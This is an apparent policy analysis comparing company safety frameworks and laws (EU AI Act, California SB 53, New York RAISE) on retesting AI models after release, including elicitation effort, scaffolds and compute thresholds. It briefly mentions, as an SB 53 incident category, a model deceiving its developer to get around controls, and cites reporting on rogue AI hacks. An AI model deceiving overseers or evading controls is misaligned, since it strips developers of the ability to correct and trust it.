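Other signatories of the Seoul commitments use variations of the same design. In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. OpenAI drew on that framework for its own five criteria. Amazon, in a framework from the same month, promised to re-evaluate released models before major updates that could meaningfully improve them. Under that wording, too, the new test is triggered by something the developer does.

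### How hard must the testers try?

A promise to test means little if testers don't try hard to draw out what a model can do, so the rules on elicitation matter as much as the thresholds. OpenAI's elicitation rules are the most demanding now in force. Its tests should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers must use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Whether they should also fine-tune the model depends on the access that attackers will have. OpenAI gives the release of weights as a case that calls for fine-tuning, so its testers have less reason to try it on a model that customers can't fine-tune.

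Google is the only one of the three to name inference compute. It will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that its tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. "Other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't name it. The words "seek to" and "appropriate" also let the testers decide how much effort to make.

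Under version 2.2 of its policy, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic used to require testers to work on models without safety training and do at least basic fine-tuning. Testers also had to consider what "a realistic attacker" could add with scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting. The company left some margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products in the months after testing, but conceded that such future effects were very hard to estimate.

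Version 3.4 has no equivalent clause and describes possible attackers only in its thresholds. The threshold for new biological weapons refers to a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. To argue convincingly that such a team could not succeed, Anthropic would presumably have to test with the tools that the team could afford, but the policy does not require any particular method. Readers can judge Anthropic's testing only afterwards, from the evaluations that each Risk Report must document.

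None of the clauses sets a token budget, although the budget made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests. A company could test with either AISI's lower limit of 2.5 million tokens or its higher limit of 50 million and plausibly claim to have met any of these clauses. OpenAI's "highest-capability tier of system settings" comes closest to ruling out the lower limit, but a setting that makes a model think hard does not determine how long it may work or how many attempts it gets.

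Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, testers would use 1% of compute for elicitation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than that, so 1% would have been enough for a serious attempt. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, along with other specific methods, because new research could make them outdated. It instead asked testers to match the expected efforts of attackers. That standard keeps pace with technology better than a fixed percentage does, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has met it.

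The companies accept that their tests will miss some capabilities. Google warns that outsiders may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk" and concludes that its tests must be conservative. Its one exception is AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google does. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If so, the result will increasingly understate the danger as tools improve, unless the company repeats the test.

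### What has obliged each company to test again?

The earliest frameworks set numerical thresholds for new tests, based on effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra training compute. If a new model performs as well as an old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold. This measure is similar to compute-equivalent gain, except that Anthropic applied it to pretrained models and not to what people later add to them.

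| Framework | What called for a new test or analysis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of post-training improvements |
| OpenAI, first version (December 2023) | More than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google, version 1 (May 2024) | As an aim: every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
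| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | The first external release; then any later version whose new abilities could undermine the case that its risk is acceptable |
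| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or has an internal one with significantly greater risks |

*Retest triggers in the three companies' frameworks. The table leaves out versions that did not change the trigger or whose changes were minor.*

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic measured post-training progress in months because it had no way to measure how large the gains were. This measure was crude, but it covered capabilities gained after release. A note in version 2.2 explained that "elicitation methods" included better prompting and agent scaffolding, and the retesting rule applied to existing models as well as new ones. Six months of progress in scaffolding could therefore require Anthropic to re-examine a model it had not changed, which it aimed to do within about a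 month.

The drawback of this approach was frequent testing, whether or not much had changed. When Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six, it explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. This is a fair objection to any fixed interval, since a company could learn less from a superficial test every three months than from a thorough one every six.

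The Risk Reports brought back a short interval, but the policy now requires Anthropic to analyse and report at the end of it, not to run new tests on old models. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed, including those that have not changed since the last report, and Anthropic publishes it with some redactions. In these respects the new duty is stronger than the old one, which led to a new assessment only after enough progress had accumulated. Anthropic must document its evaluations and their results, but it may analyse similar models together, and it could meet the deadline with results from before the latest scaffolds existed.

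Google uses two checks to decide whether a new version of a released model needs the full set of dangerous-capability tests. While preparing the version, it checks whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better than the last version it fully tested. If so, it checks whether the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It reruns the full set only if both answers are yes. The first check usually follows a round of post-training and draws on information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks.

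OpenAI's rule is broader because it covers changes in how people can use a model as well as changes to the model. Opening a model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding significant new features can require a new assessment. An agent that OpenAI uses only internally can also require one if it substantially advances the frontier. A version that OpenAI itself fine-tunes or distils from a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

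These rules give different answers for the three kinds of later gain that outsiders are most likely to bring about.

| Change after release | Anthropic, 3.4 | Google, 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside builds a better scaffold | No immediate duty; the next Risk Report covers the model | No automatic retest; monitoring may lead Google to reassess the risk | No automatic retest; OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" |
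| Inference becomes cheaper | As above | No automatic retest; Google may test more often if progress erodes its safety margin | Only if OpenAI changes the deployment significantly, for example with a new long-running mode |
| A third party fine-tunes the model | As above | No; the rule covers versions that Google deploys | Opening the model to fine-tuning can require a test, but each later fine-tune does not |

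*What the three current frameworks require when someone other than the developer improves a released model.*

In almost every cell of the table, the duty to test depends on an action by the developer, such as releasing a model, updating it or changing the terms of access. The thresholds are broader. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what "a tool-augmented model" can do, and Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Both companies recognise that the danger may come from a whole system, but their retest rules mostly apply to the model and its releases.

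A practical defence of this is that a company with thousands of customers cannot test every scaffold they build and would not know about most of them. It can instead leave a margin when it first tests the model, so that ordinary improvements won't carry the model past the threshold before the next test. This defence depends on the size of the margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, which the company later dropped because the science was too immature to determine the right figure. A single enhancement of the kind Davidson and colleagues surveyed could use up most of a sixfold margin, and people often combine several. The comparison is rough, since a test with good elicitation already includes some of those gains, but it gives no reason to think a margin can replace repeated testing.

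The current triggers also depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic decides whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than its predecessors, Google decides whether an improvement is "material", and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. The old numerical triggers were hard for outsiders to check too, because only the companies could calculate effective compute. Outsiders can easily verify only one of the current triggers, which is whether a Risk Report has come out within six months of the last.

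### When an outside scaffold doubles the success rate

Suppose a company releases a model through its API in January. In the company's tests, the model completed 20% of a set of tasks that stand in for making a known biological weapon, and the company had decided that 30% would be cause for alarm. In April, an outside research group publishes a scaffold that lets the same model complete 40%. The company has not changed the weights or the terms of access.

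If the company is Anthropic, the scaffold does not require an extra analysis. Anthropic must do one only when it releases a more capable model or discovers greater risks in an internal one. The next Risk Report must cover the model. If the last report came out on 31 March, the next is due between the end of June and the end of September. In that report, Anthropic would have to assess the remaining biological risk and discuss whether the model had crossed the threshold. It would not have to run the tests again with the new scaffold, though ignoring a published result would fit badly with its promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

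The wait could be as long as about seven months, because a report describes the company's models and activities as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A scaffold that appeared just after that date might go unexamined until the next report. In this example the delay may do limited harm, because Anthropic already promises to maintain filters, access controls and security measures for the lower biological threshold. If the scaffold had doubled the model's success at hacking instead, the policy would have no threshold to compare that improvement with. The Risk Report would have to discuss hacking only if Anthropic had chosen to include it among its threat models.

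Google's two-part rule does not apply here because there is no new version of the model. Google says its risk management continues after deployment, and its sources of information include external evaluations and monitoring of released products. It "may" update its risk assessment in response. A conscientious team would probably rerun the tests, but the framework does not require it.

Google might also miss the gain when it next updates the model, because it would compare the new version with the last one it had fully tested. Suppose the new version completes 21% of the tasks with Google's old scaffold and 42% with the outside one. On the old scaffold, it is barely better than its predecessor, so Google could reasonably conclude that no full assessment is necessary. The outside scaffold improves both versions by about the same amount, so comparing them does not reveal the gain. Google would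 notice it only by using the outside scaffold in the quick danger tests that it "may" run at this stage.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an outside scaffold does not count as a new or updated deployment. But OpenAI also promises to monitor "changes to the elicitation techniques" and to reassess its evaluations when needed. This is the only clause in the three frameworks that expressly commits a company to watch for better elicitation methods. The obvious way for OpenAI to honour it is to add the scaffold to its own testing tools. That would make the test harder for the next model, but the model already on sale would be tested this way only if OpenAI chose to re-evaluate it.

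The company's legal compliance document goes further. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to do a new risk assessment and update its report if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are further post-training, riskier uses or integrations in OpenAI's own systems, and serious incidents. The examples don't include an outside scaffold, but they are only illustrative, and a result of 40% against an alarm level of 30% seems to provide reasonable grounds.

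OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can decline if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". In the example, OpenAI could use that wording to argue that they haven't, because the weights are the same and the researchers only found an ability the model already had, or that they have, because people can now do twice as much with the model. OpenAI can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though customers might keep using the old one.

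A company can rely less on retesting if it applies safeguards before it has proof that they are needed. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Anthropic committed to doing the same in version 2.2. If the company in the example had done so in January, the filters and monitoring would already have been in place when the scaffold appeared. But this approach protects against only one threshold at a time, and the same scaffold might also bring the model closer to the next one, which the company has not yet prepared for. The approach also relies on the company controlling access to the model. If the model had been released with open weights, anyone could have run the scaffold on a copy without the filters, and a new test could have informed only the company's decision about its next release.

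## What does the law require of a model's developer after release?

A company that writes its own framework can leave itself free to disregard a better scaffold. Laws restrict that freedom to very different degrees. The European Union requires the developer of a powerful model to keep assessing it for as long as it is on the market. In California, most duties arise at release, and the developer has a large say in what counts as a new release.

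### Which models the European rules cover

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for models. The lower tier covers general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The model's developer, called the "provider" in the Act, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

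The upper tier applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this tier. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the tier could in principle cover a smaller model that became powerful by other means.

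A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good filters still poses systemic risks that need managing.

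The presumption may soon cover many more companies than expected. The independent experts who drafted the European code of practice for these models assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, though only a few of those would be at the frontier.

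Providers in the upper tier have four further duties, summarised in the European Commission's answers to common questions. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a provider from any of these duties.

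### Later versions count as the same model

Whether these duties continue after release depends on what counts as "the model". In the Commission's reading, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider, before or after release. If the developer of the coding model fine-tunes it for network security in June and sells it under a new name, it is still the January model under this reading, and the duty to assess and reduce its risks has applied throughout.

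The rule also helps developers, because a new version does not automatically require a complete new procedure. The Commission accepts continuous measures combined with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

Training compute also adds up over a model's lifecycle. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later spends another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Under the guidelines, providers below the threshold should therefore keep tracking the total after release. A provider might dispute counting compute spent after release, because the passage the Commission relies on in the Act's preamble refers to computation that enhances a model "prior to deployment". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

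Computation spent on using the model does not count towards the total, however much it improves the results, unless the output goes back into training. If a provider has a model write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must include the computation for all 100.

The broad reading delays compliance for older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the guidelines apply this grace period to these models "throughout their entire lifecycle". If a provider released a model in early 2025 and fine-tunes it in 2026, the new version seems to have the 2027 deadline too, even if it is much more capable than the original.

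These requirements cover work done by the provider or on its behalf. The Commission applies a different test to anyone else who modifies a model: they become a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third as much compute as the original training.

### When must the provider assess the model again?

The AI Act states the duties in general terms, and the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and other companies must show this another way.

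Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a careful company might write that its explanation holds only if no available scaffold raises the model's success rate above 30%.

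The signatory must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case. One of the Code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". These are three of the main sources of capability gains after release, and the company frameworks do not list them together in this way. Other examples include a change in how people use the model or build it into other systems, a serious incident or near miss, and any development suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

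To update the report, the signatory must again identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable, although it can reuse any earlier work that still applies. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or, if necessary, withdraw the model.

The Code fairly clearly covers the case of the outside scaffold that doubled a model's success at a biological task. Even if the provider argued that the model had not changed, the result would suggest that the original assessment was inaccurate, and the Code does not require the provider to have caused the change. The Code also refers to integrations in AI systems generally, while OpenAI's compliance document mentions only OpenAI's own.

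The deadline for the assessment depends on who makes the change. If the provider deliberately changes the model, for instance by giving it a new tool, it must complete the assessment before customers get the new version. If the reason for the assessment comes from outside, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The Code does not specify a number of days, and a dangerous scaffold could spread in the meantime.

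For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. OpenAI's compliance document mentions exceptions for unchanged models and those about to be superseded. The Code also exempts a model no riskier than another that has already passed a full assessment. To count as unchanged, a model must keep the same capabilities and the same "affordances", the Code's term for things like access to tools and computing power. A model with the same weights but a much larger inference budget may therefore not qualify.

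Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their own frameworks. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, user access or inference compute, among other things. A company could choose to retest every time it doubles the number of tokens a customer may use on one task, but the Code doesn't require that trigger.

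The European rule is therefore broad enough to cover every kind of later gain that outsiders can measure. Its weak point is the word "materially", because the provider judges first whether a change is material, and it has little commercial reason to conclude that its own safety case has failed. The AI Office can challenge that judgement only if it learns of the change.

### How hard must the provider test, and what must it watch?

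The Code's standard for elicitation is stricter on paper than those in the three company frameworks. Signatories must use techniques that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Examples include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its inference compute, scaffolds and tools. At a minimum, testers must match what the relevant attackers could get the model to do and how people are likely to use it, including with scaffolds that the company knows of and that are already common with similar models.

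Like the frameworks, the Code sets no token budget, but a regulator could use its comparison with attackers to judge whether a company's budget was large enough. If a plausible criminal group could pay for the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed in its hacking tests, a company that stopped at 2.5 million would struggle to claim that it had matched that group. The Code also requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part.

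Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for the chance that testers missed something. The Code adopts the idea behind Anthropic's old sixfold buffer but sets no number. The provider has to justify the size of its margin to the AI Office.

After release, signatories have to look for evidence that the risk has become unacceptable. They can collect reports from users, pay people who find faults, follow public leaderboards, and search software repositories and forums to see how people use the model. A provider that did this competently would probably notice a popular new scaffold, but would be less likely to notice one that a criminal group kept private, particularly if the group ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

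The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and ordinarily can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. With this access, outside researchers could try far more scaffolds than a signatory's own staff. Signatories don't have to grant this access if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

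A provider that learns its model was directly or indirectly involved in a serious incident must send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The provider must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report no more than 60 days after that. Indirect involvement includes harm done by an agent that another firm built on the model, so the duty can cover capabilities gained after release.

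### The Commission's powers and the Digital Omnibus

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). Until then, the AI Office treated signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate could matter most for capabilities gained after release, because officials could test a model with a new scaffold without waiting for its provider.

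Signing the Code affects how the Commission uses these powers. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code and may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Other providers can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, including questions about changes made after release. The Commission advises them to compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps.

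Enforcement also requires staff who can judge a risk assessment. The safety chapter's drafters supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments. Without such staff, the office would depend on providers to tell it when a new technique had made an old assessment obsolete.

The EU Council gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments appear to leave the duties of model providers unchanged. The European Parliament's press release on its vote, *AI Act* (2026), described them as simplification that kept the law's main provisions. Philip Haynes's summary in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*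 lists delays to some requirements, lighter obligations for smaller organisations and new restrictions on sexual deepfakes, none of which directly concerns the systemic-risk tier. The new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

### California's duties begin with a release

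The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers fewer companies and requires less of them after release. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning one above the 10^26 threshold. The revenue threshold for large developers applies to the previous calendar year and includes their affiliates' revenue.

The compute total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not inference. A model can therefore cross the threshold after release, as in Europe.

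A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer's report must include the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law broadly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Qualifying conduct includes giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight.

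SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report. One company could use a fixed rise in benchmark scores as its threshold, and another could leave the decision to its managers. A long round of reinforcement learning would qualify under most sensible definitions. New tools are harder to classify, because a developer can connect a model to a web browser or a debugger without changing its weights. If the company offers the same model with a larger token limit, it could reasonably say that it has modified the service rather than the model.

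This flexibility was deliberate. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. As a result, two companies could make the same change to similar models and only one would have to publish a report.

The outside scaffold in the biological example would not trigger a report under any reading. The developer has released nothing new, so the event that creates the duty to report has not occurred. It would have to act only if its own framework committed it to.

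The scaffold may indirectly limit what the company can say about its model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If the company learned of the scaffold in April and still told customers in May that its model could not help make a known pathogen, it might break this rule. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can comply by making no new statement.

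### Reports to the state

Some Californian duties continue between releases. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer, notes that these summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. A company that built a powerful scaffold for its own researchers might have to describe the risk in such a summary before any customer saw the product. But the developer only has to summarise assessments, so the duty is useful only if the developer has made one.

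All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

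That is narrower than the European list, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. The difference has already mattered in practice. SB 53 did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hacking incident, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the news site Mission Local.

The public will see little of what companies report. CalMatters (2025) found that people cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted. The Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that does not identify companies. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether an incident came from a model's original abilities or from something a customer added.

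California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A company with revenue of $500 million could face a European fine about 15 times as large, and the gap widens for larger companies because the European maximum rises with revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up in California, but SB 53 does not let the Attorney General order a recall.

### How far has California got?

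The most detailed study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The study describes the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and then checks their claims. Policymakers can use the results to write better rules later, instead of choosing now between acting too early and acting too late.

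Ten months after the law took effect, the report listed basic choices still to be made: which companies such policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also says that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Until the state can verify developers' claims, it will depend on them to say when a released model has become more dangerous.

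The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason to read them with some care. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Still, their view that SB 53 is "a critical first step" is modest, and they say it should not be the last. California's government seems to agree, and on 18 November 2026 it announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

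### New York and other jurisdictions

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It differs mainly in supervision. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

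Officials would learn of an accident sooner under the shorter deadline, but it does nothing about a capability gain that has not yet caused one. The Illinois law also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute notes in its comparison of the three states.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. This lifecycle requirement resembles the European approach, but the Act has no equivalent of the Code's list of changes that call for a new assessment.

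### Which later changes create a new duty?

European law and American state laws differ most when a model's weights stay the same. A provider in Europe must check whether its reasons for accepting the risk still hold, while a developer under the state laws mainly has to check whether it is releasing something new.

| Change after release | EU AI Act, as applied through the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) |
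|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Yes, if the change materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable; the new assessment must come before release | Yes, if the new version is "substantially modified" by the developer's own criteria | As in California |
| The developer gives it new tools | Yes, on the same condition | Uncertain; the developer's criteria decide | As in California |
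| The model runs with more inference compute | Yes, on the same condition; if users add the compute, within a reasonable time after the developer learns of it | Probably not, unless the developer's framework promises it | As in California |
| A stranger enhances the model | Yes, on the same condition, within a reasonable time after the developer learns of it | No, unless the developer's framework promises it | As in California |

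*Whether a change after release obliges the original developer to make a new assessment (EU) or publish a new report (California and New York). Duties to report incidents apply in every case.*

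## When is someone who changes or builds on a model covered?

A software firm can make another company's coding model more dangerous by fine-tuning it or building a better scaffold for it. In Europe, the original developer may then have to reassess the model. Whether the firm has duties of its own depends largely on how much training it has done. The EU AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's guidelines address this with a test for downstream modifiers, the people and companies that further train or alter someone else's model.

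### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third as much training compute as the original developer.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the rules, describes significant change as the core test and the fraction as a rule of thumb. In principle, the European Commission could hold a modifier responsible for a small fine-tune with a large effect. But it has told companies that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. A firm far below that line could reasonably rely on that statement.

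The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a set of examples takes about ten times as much compute as training one with 10 billion. A fixed limit would therefore make a firm a provider sooner if it modified the larger model, even if it used the same data. The Commission expects that a modification above one third will change the systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. It offers no measurements to support that fraction.

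Many modifiers will not know how much compute the developer used. If they cannot estimate it, they apply one third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the upper tier of duties. The Act's preamble limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, but the Commission does not explain how that limit would apply to these duties. A firm can document its fine-tuning separately, but it can hardly test how the fine-tuning affects hacking ability without testing the whole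 model.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it can be unclear who modified it, because the customer supplies the examples but the developer's servers change the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If it decided that the developer had made the change, the one-third rule would not apply. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a draft would have allowed a developer's own modifications to create a new model, while the final version treats them as part of the original model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, later answers from the AI Office also link responsibility to the degree of modification and operational control.

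### Applying the rule

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently pass the line. These invented cases show how the calculation works.

| Original training compute | What the outsider does | One-third line | Does the outsider become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Fine-tunes with 5 × 10^23 (1%) | About 1.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 5 × 10^25, but the outsider cannot find out or estimate this | Trains further with 4 × 10^24 (8%) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
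| 9 × 10^24 | Trains further with 2 × 10^24 (22%) | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| 4 × 10^24 | Adds a scaffold, with no training | About 1.3 × 10^24 | No |

*Illustrations of the indicative test. The Commission could reach a different conclusion in an individual case.*

The 1% fine-tune would have to be more than thirty times larger to reach the line. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing power. At that price, the fine-tune would cost about $350,000, and reaching the line would cost about $12 million. The indicator doesn't measure how much capability the firm gains. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes a case in which fine-tuning on scientific text greatly improved a model's mathematics. That fine-tuning used about 10% of the original compute, so it would also fall below the line.

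If the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold falls to a fifth of its usual level. A customer who modifies the model can therefore become a provider just because the developer kept the figure secret.

In the 22% case, the combined training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original developer had done all the training, the model would have passed the threshold for systemic risk. Because an outsider did the last part, the developer's total stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The outsider is not a provider. Neither company has the upper tier of duties unless the Commission designates the model or finds the change significant despite its small size.

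Suppose the scaffold in the last case gives a fivefold compute-equivalent gain. On the tasks where it helps, the model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, though its counted compute is still 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A scaffold may improve only a few skills, so this gain does not prove that the model belongs in the upper tier, but the compute figure gives the Commission no reason to check.

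### Four ways to stay below a threshold

A developer can also keep its own model below a compute threshold by fine-tuning, reusing other models, expanding an existing model or using more compute for inference (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

A developer could exploit a loophole by training a model to just under the compute threshold and then fine-tuning it on general data. Europe largely prevents this by adding up the developer's compute over the model's lifecycle. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted American rules to count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They calculated from published scaling data that a 14.4% increase in compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest general improvement they could distinguish from chance. The Commission's threshold for outsiders is an increase of one third,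 more than twice as large, which by the same formula lowers the error by about 4%. Neither the 15% nor the one-third threshold is a good guide to narrow fine-tuning, which can greatly improve one skill with much less compute.

Reuse includes distillation, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, keep it off the market and sell only the smaller model that learned from it. The European rules did not address this when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. The Commission has since decided that the developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the smaller model's total. The developer might still have duties for the teacher, because the Commission also regards a model as on the market when a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product.

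In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. This saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the training compute because part of the model is already trained. At the upper end, a developer could match a model that would normally need 10^25 FLOP by using 2.4 × 10^24. The Commission counts the compute used to train the reused weights, but not the compute that the method saved.

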